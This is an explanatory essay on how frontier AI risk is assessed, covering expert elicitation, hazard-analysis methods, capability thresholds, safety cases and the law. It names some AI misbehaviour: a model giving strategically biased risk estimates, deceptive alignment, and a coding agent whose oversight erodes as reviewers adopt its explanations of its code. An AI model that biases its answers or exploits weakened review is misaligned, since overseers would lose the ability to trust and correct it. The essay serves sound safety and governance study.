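When there is little data, analysts turn to expert judgement, as the nuclear industry has. A structured method such as Delphi, in which experts give estimates, discuss or compare their reasons, and then estimate again, can reduce individual biases, but it can't supply knowledge that nobody has. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 specialists, who noted that few people know enough about both AI and the danger being assessed, such as biological weapons.

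The cyber study shows some of the difficulties. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as one might expect if they knew their colleagues disagreed. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with an average of 0.38. One expert estimated that a factor would be a third of its level without AI, apparently overlooking the starting figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

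Checking whether the experts were right is harder. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but there is no such record of AI catastrophes, which the models are meant to help prevent. Experts' forecasts of AI's abilities offer a partial check, and AISI's underestimates of AI's hacking skills aren't encouraging. But experts who underestimate what AI can do could still overestimate how much harm will follow.

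Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a risk model when nobody can check the whole. For example, experts could predict how often a new AI model will complete each stage of a simulated attack before anyone runs the test. Analysts could then give more weight to those who predicted well. This would identify some people who are poor at predicting simpler things, but it would not reveal who is best at predicting catastrophes.

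Language models could make estimates much more cheaply than people, but using them to estimate the dangers of AI is somewhat circular. Jackson and colleagues warn that a more capable model might give strategically biased answers. Even without such bias, a model may repeat views common in its training data.

### Are rough numbers better than none?

Touzet and colleagues argue that numbers make it easier to compare risks, see where AI adds most to a danger, decide what to study next, and state how uncertain an estimate is. Murray and colleagues add that published figures let experts find exactly where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "moderate" may not notice that one means 1 per cent and the other means 20 per cent.

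The invoice example supports this argument. If the employee skips 20 per cent of the phone calls instead of 4, the expected number of thefts rises from 0.1 to 0.42 a year, so the company has a good reason to count skipped calls. The company can also compare some remedies without knowing exactly how often forgeries fool the agent. Making the phone check fail half as often halves the thefts, whether the agent accepts 10 per cent of forgeries or 40. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about using several models, which may give different estimates of the total damage but the same answer about which remedy works best.

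The main objection is that people trust numbers more than they should, a bias that Touzet and colleagues themselves warn of. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) shows how this could happen. It divides an estimated 500 billion dollars of yearly cybercrime among ten kinds of attack. One row lists 2 million attempts at email fraud and similar deception, a success rate of 17 per cent and an average loss of 250,000 dollars, for a total of 85 billion dollars. The authors chose the 17 per cent as an illustrative value, though it looks like a measurement. They clearly warn against using their figures for decisions about releasing a model, but someone who copies the table into a presentation may leave the warning out.

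Adding detail to a model can make this worse. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that complicated models were worthwhile with such poor data, since small changes in weak assumptions can greatly change the result.

How accurate a probability estimate must be depends on its use. A rough estimate can be enough to choose between two safeguards, but showing that a system is safe enough is much harder. Jackson and colleagues point out that many models of AI risk give only a lower bound on the risk, because they cover only some of the ways harm could happen. If the combined risk from nine kinds of attack is below a regulator's limit, a tenth kind that the model omits could still push the total above it. A low total is therefore weak evidence of safety, but a high total could be a good reason to stop.

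Touzet and colleagues propose using probabilities together with firm guarantees. They looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines and found that all five combine the two. The most unacceptable events require a guarantee that they can't happen under stated conditions, while probabilities cover the wider range of risks. In one arrangement they suggest for AI, developers would build and regularly update risk models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance.

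The invoice company could do this on a small scale. The bank's daily cap on payments is a firm limit, and the 640 dollars a year is a probabilistic estimate of what the company might lose within that limit. For loss of control, an assessment would have to rely mostly on guarantees, because the probabilities are so poorly known. But Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that today's models are too opaque for strong guarantees about their behaviour, and they call for research into AI that developers can prove safe.

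## Do AI companies and regulators use these methods?

An AI company needs methods that can find missing safeguards without probability estimates, because the probabilities for loss of control are so poorly known. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) of the Centre for the Governance of AI looked for suitable methods in other industries. They started from the 2019 edition of the IEC's catalogue and added techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They found more than 100 techniques and selected ten.

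| Technique | What the company does | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario analysis | Describes several possible futures and looks for the risks in each | Recommended |
| Fishbone method | Starts from a risk and keeps asking what could cause it | Recommended |
| Risk typologies and taxonomies | Sorts known risks into categories and looks for gaps | Strongly recommended |
| Causal mapping | Draws causes and consequences and how they affect one another | Recommended |
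| Delphi technique | Collects and compares experts' forecasts | Strongly recommended |
| Cross-impact analysis | Asks experts how one event would change the chance of others | Encouraged |
| Bow tie analysis | Draws a risk's causes on one side and its consequences on the other, with the safeguards between | Recommended |
| STPA | Looks for commands that could be unsafe | Encouraged |
| Checklists | Gives staff standard questions for routine decisions | Encouraged |
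| Risk matrices | Combines likelihood and severity in a grid | Strongly recommended |

The three most strongly recommended techniques are sorting risks, polling experts and filling in a risk matrix. A company can do all three without knowing what any part of an AI model does, which makes them easy to adopt. But a matrix can rank risks in the wrong order, and experts can't supply knowledge that nobody has yet. STPA could help a company find a missing safeguard, but it got the weakest recommendation.

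Koessler and Schuett left FMEA, HAZOP and fault tree analysis off their list. They regarded these methods as traditional tools for hardware, and possibly too simple for catastrophes in which technical, economic and political causes interact. They did include bow tie diagrams, one half of which is a fault tree.

They also left out human reliability analysis, the family of methods that includes SHERPA, because they saw no routine task at an AGI company that could cause a catastrophe if an employee did it badly. They advised companies to reconsider if employees ever had to oversee a dangerous AI system. Employees arguably do this now when they review code written by agents, which is the kind of step SHERPA was made for. A tired reviewer who skips a check might let a dangerous change through.

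### Thresholds instead of hazards

Companies have mostly built their safety policies around capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Twelve such policies existed by the time METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. A group of company leaders recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so, according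 to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. OpenAI had announced in August that it was rewriting the framework's rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

A capability threshold describes what an AI model can do, but the risk also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well the likely targets can defend themselves. The same model could therefore be more dangerous next year without crossing any threshold. Ziosi and colleagues contrast capability thresholds with the rule for British nuclear plants, which limits risk directly. Under that rule, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

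Many companies also judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to a baseline such as the company's previous model or a competitor's current one. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then gradually rise unnoticed. If each model is allowed to be 10 per cent riskier than the last, the eighth new model can be more than twice as risky as the original (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1), even though each one passed.

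OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 to meet new legal duties, comes closer to a conventional risk assessment. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Risks in scope include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes a billion dollars of damage. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm for every category except manipulation, where its approach is at an early stage. But the published risk tiers describe abilities, such as evading detection "across a variety of evaluation methods", and contain no probabilities.

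OpenAI mentions "structured processes" for finding risks, as well as threat models, tests and expert advice, but it does not name FMEA, HAZOP, STPA or any other established method of hazard analysis. It was more open about this in 2022, when its team published the hazard analysis of Codex with severity and probability ratings. The company may still use such methods internally. Google uses STPA, but the examples its engineers have published concern software such as Maps, not its AI models.

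Companies also publish reports on individual models, such as Anthropic's risk reports on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's framework requires a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold. Listing these conditions helps later readers judge when to stop relying on the assessment.

### OpenAI's safety cases

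In late September 2026, OpenAI published its first guidelines for safety cases in frontier training. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. Before starting or continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run, the training team writes the safety case. Someone else then looks for holes in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run.

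Under the guidelines, a senior leader is also directly responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in performance reviews. Auditors must have enough access to check the argument. The company also needs a plan for pausing every affected run at once if somebody finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case. At the time of the announcement, OpenAI was still implementing these practices.

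OpenAI extended the idea in November with *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. The paper introduces safety cases and a review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

The dissent report is probably the best part of this procedure, because the two hospital FMEA teams and the drone wargame both suggest that a second group will find problems the first one missed. But the safety case itself has to cover training the model to behave well, containing it, and monitoring it. None of the requirements that 卜 reports is a hazard analysis, so a team could describe all three kinds of safeguard in detail without listing the hazards they are supposed to prevent.

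### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to TensorFeed. It requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework that assesses catastrophic risks, including loss of control. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Its voluntary code of practice gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply.

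OpenAI wrote its governance framework to satisfy both sets of rules, so the framework shows how one company interprets them. OpenAI identifies systemic risks, develops scenarios for how they could arise, models them, and estimates their probability and severity where it can. It then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and records the result in a model report. For its most capable models in the EU, it considers every six months whether that report needs updating, and sooner if something seriously undermines the reasons for accepting the risk.

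These steps closely follow ISO's identification, analysis and evaluation. But OpenAI's account of its duties includes no requirement to use a particular method. On that reading, a company could model a risk with STPA, an event tree or a series of meetings with security experts. One reasonable argument for this freedom is that no method has a strong record on frontier AI, so a law that prescribed FMEA might entrench a poor choice. However, a regulator may find it hard to tell a thorough analysis from a superficial one.

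Technical standards usually supply this kind of detail, but Carlucci and colleagues report that there is no established risk management standard for general-purpose AI yet. OpenAI cites ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, as an influence. Ziosi and colleagues note that this standard and its companion on AI risk mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task. IEC 63187, a standard still in development, takes a more modern approach to risk and is not tied to any particular technology, but Carlucci and colleagues report doubts that it will fully cover advanced general-purpose AI.

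### Who is responsible for what?

Because AI companies have published so little hazard analysis, Carlucci and colleagues tried to do such an analysis from outside in June 2026. They studied a hypothetical but typical frontier AI company that uses a coding agent on its own software. Such an agent might be able to change the tools the company uses to train and test future models. The researchers define loss of control in this setting as people no longer being able to reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

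They set the older methods aside for several reasons. FMEA lists the failures of individual components and is less suited to harm that arises from how components interact. HAZOP needs well-defined parts, each with a clear intended function, and does not account for an adversary. Fault trees and event trees trace harm to failed components and assume an identifiable trigger, which a gradual loss of control may not have.

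These objections are plausible, but Carlucci and colleagues did not test them by trying the older methods on the same company. The objection to HAZOP also applies to FRAM, one of the methods they chose, because FRAM's analysts assume that nobody is deliberately working against the safeguards. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

Carlucci and colleagues chose STPA, FRAM and System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), and applied the three in parallel. STECA is related to STPA but is meant for systems that exist only as a plan. The analyst takes a document describing how an organisation intends to work and checks whether someone is assigned to give each command, whether that person gets the necessary feedback, and whether different people's duties fit together. AI companies publish no such document, so the researchers wrote one for their generic company, using the safety frameworks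 of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reports on individual models, and the law.

The analysis produced about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The public documents were fairly detailed about technical controls, such as restrictions on what an agent can access, but much less so about who decides on them. Four duties had no named owner:

- keeping the rules on access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risks and writing the quarterly summaries
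- pausing, restricting or redirecting the AI's work
- reporting incidents

The second of these is a legal duty, so outsiders might reasonably expect to know who carries it out. When a document doesn't assign a duty to anyone, the omission is easy to overlook because the sentence still sounds complete. For example, "The company will pause the agent if necessary" leaves out who decides that it is necessary.

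The documents also named technical mechanisms for enforcing limits, but not the people who write and revise those limits. Reviewers check each change to the software separately, so many small, sensible exceptions could add up to much weaker rules without anyone having approved the combined change.

Carlucci and colleagues also found that the documents gave one named party the authority to widen the use of a model temporarily before an audit, but gave nobody the matching authority to narrow it. The invoice company would have the same problem if its finance manager could raise the agent's payment limit during a busy month and nobody had the job of lowering it again.

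These are all gaps in what companies publish, and they may well have filled them internally. OpenAI's September guidelines have since publicly filled part of one gap by naming the kinds of leader who can veto a training run. But the guidelines cover training, not how widely a company uses a model afterwards, which is where Carlucci and colleagues found the imbalance.

### A command that comes too late

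Carlucci and colleagues drew a simple control structure for the STPA. In it, a safety team oversees engineers and the agent, and the engineers and agent change the company's software. The researchers identified eight hazards, including safeguards that no longer match what the model can do.

The safety team can stop the agent, but the command is unsafe if it comes after the agent has done the damage. The command could be late because the warning reaches the team late, or because the team understands the warning at once but has to wait for permission. In the second case, everyone has followed procedure correctly, and a faster warning would not help. The company would have to let someone stop the agent first and seek approval afterwards.

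With FRAM, they asked how good safeguards might wear away through ordinary work, and found four ways.

**Safeguards can weaken together.** The engineers, the agent, the reviewers and the monitoring are all subject to the same policies and pressures. People want to work faster, grow tired of false alarms and come to trust the agent. Suppose, for illustration, that three independent safeguards each miss 5 per cent of dangerous changes, so one in 8,000 gets past all three. If each safeguard starts missing 10 per cent, which might look tolerable to the people in charge of it, one in 1,000 gets through. Someone therefore has to assess the safeguards as a group.

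The company may replace the agent's model overnight and leave in place safeguards suited to the old one. Unlike gradual loosening, the replacement happens on a specific date, so a company could require a review of the safeguards before making the change.

The agent's work can become the standard for judging it. As the agent writes more of the company's software, tests and documentation, reviewers gradually come to see its habits as normal. If it has a consistent bias, the tests it writes may contain the same bias.

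Reviewers can adopt the agent's explanation of its code. The agent submits the code with an account of what it does, and a reviewer who reads the account first tends to check whether the code fits it instead of asking what else the code might do. More time would not necessarily solve this, since even a careful reviewer has already read the agent's account.

Testing the model alone would not reveal any of these problems. Even an honest but somewhat overconfident agent could cause all four.

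### How far to trust an analysis from outside

Carlucci and colleagues worked only from public documents. This matters most for FRAM, which is meant for observing how people actually work, because a company's published procedures describe how the work should be done. They therefore can't say whether reviewers at any company adopt the agent's explanations, or how often. The lack of information was less of an obstacle than they expected, but only in the sense that they could still build a plausible model. People inside a company would have to judge whether the model resembles it.

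They also did not rank the hazards, because that would have required records of incidents and reviewers' workloads, and they thought estimates made without such records would look more precise than they were. That decision is sensible, but a company that received the list would still have to decide which of the 50 gaps to close first.

Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts might have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards. They also used language models to suggest accident scenarios and patterns of erosion, which may have influenced what they considered. But they discarded two patterns that many analysts would have kept, one because it was unrealistic given the company's safeguards and the other because it was only ordinary software maintenance.

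Their main proposal is that regulators ask companies for figures over time as well as descriptions of safeguards. A company could report how many exceptions to its rules are in force, how old they are, and how much agent-written code each reviewer has to handle. The public would see summaries, and an auditor would see the full data in confidence.

According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, outside assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will work within the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. If their task includes studying how people use the safeguards, they could learn much more than Carlucci and colleagues did about how the work is done in practice.

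### Safety cases without hazard analysis

Feakins and colleagues criticised AI safety cases in March 2026, before OpenAI published its guidelines. Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, and AI researchers often justify using them by citing their success in such industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification holds only if AI companies also adopt the methods that made safety cases successful there.

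In those industries, engineers first identify the hazards. They remove the ones they can, reduce the risk from the rest, and keep a log of who is dealing with each hazard. Someone then has to accept responsibility for the risk that remains. The safety case presents the results of this work as an argument. Without this work, the safety case can turn into what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision the company has already made.

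Feakins and colleagues also find it unclear what counts as a hazard in this literature. Some AI safety cases cover only catastrophes, which one influential paper defines as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that has learned the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches that level. Separating hazards from losses resolves this. Pursuing the wrong goal is a hazard in any system where it can lead to harm, and the size of the possible loss determines how much effort the hazard deserves.

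Their own example of a better safety case is less convincing. It is an argument that a model will not cause a catastrophe, supported by evidence about deceptive alignment and about help with weapons of mass destruction. For each hazard, it covers controls during development, at release and afterwards. Both hazards were already familiar from earlier AI safety cases, so although the example shows a good way to organise evidence about known hazards, it does not show that established hazard analysis would find new ones.

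Another objection applies to safety cases of any kind. Feakins and colleagues cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Both could be right, because a team with a deadline has a strong incentive to argue for the conclusion it needs. OpenAI's dissent report is a sensible remedy, provided its writer feels free to disagree.

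In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its safety case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the handling of the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said the three had broken its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this. Whoever is right, a written procedure for dissent is of little use if employees think they could lose their jobs for using it. Feakins and colleagues similarly argue that more capable and opaque AI systems have an even greater need for a safe organisation around them, and they criticise a suggestion that safety culture matters mainly for less capable AI.

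### Why companies prefer to test the model

The companies have a good reason to put testing first. OpenAI had to run Astra to establish that it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems, which no worksheet or control diagram could have shown. Tests also produce evidence about the particular model a company wants to release, which may have abilities that nobody included in an earlier analysis.

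If a model clearly lacks a dangerous ability, a company can rule out many scenarios at once without working out each path to harm. OpenAI treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, and adds a safety margin. Koessler and Schuett wanted companies to adopt more methods from other industries, but wrote that companies also had to test their models for dangerous abilities and tendencies.

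This argument weakens as models improve, because fewer tests can rule anything out. Once Astra reached Critical, its safety depended on the safeguards and the people operating them. Similarly, OpenAI already expects to limit harmful manipulation better by monitoring how people use a model than by testing the model before release.

Tests of the model also can't replace an analysis of the company. One hazard is that a model's abilities outgrow its safeguards. A test can reveal this, but someone then has to strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. Carlucci and colleagues could not tell from the published documents who was responsible for doing so.
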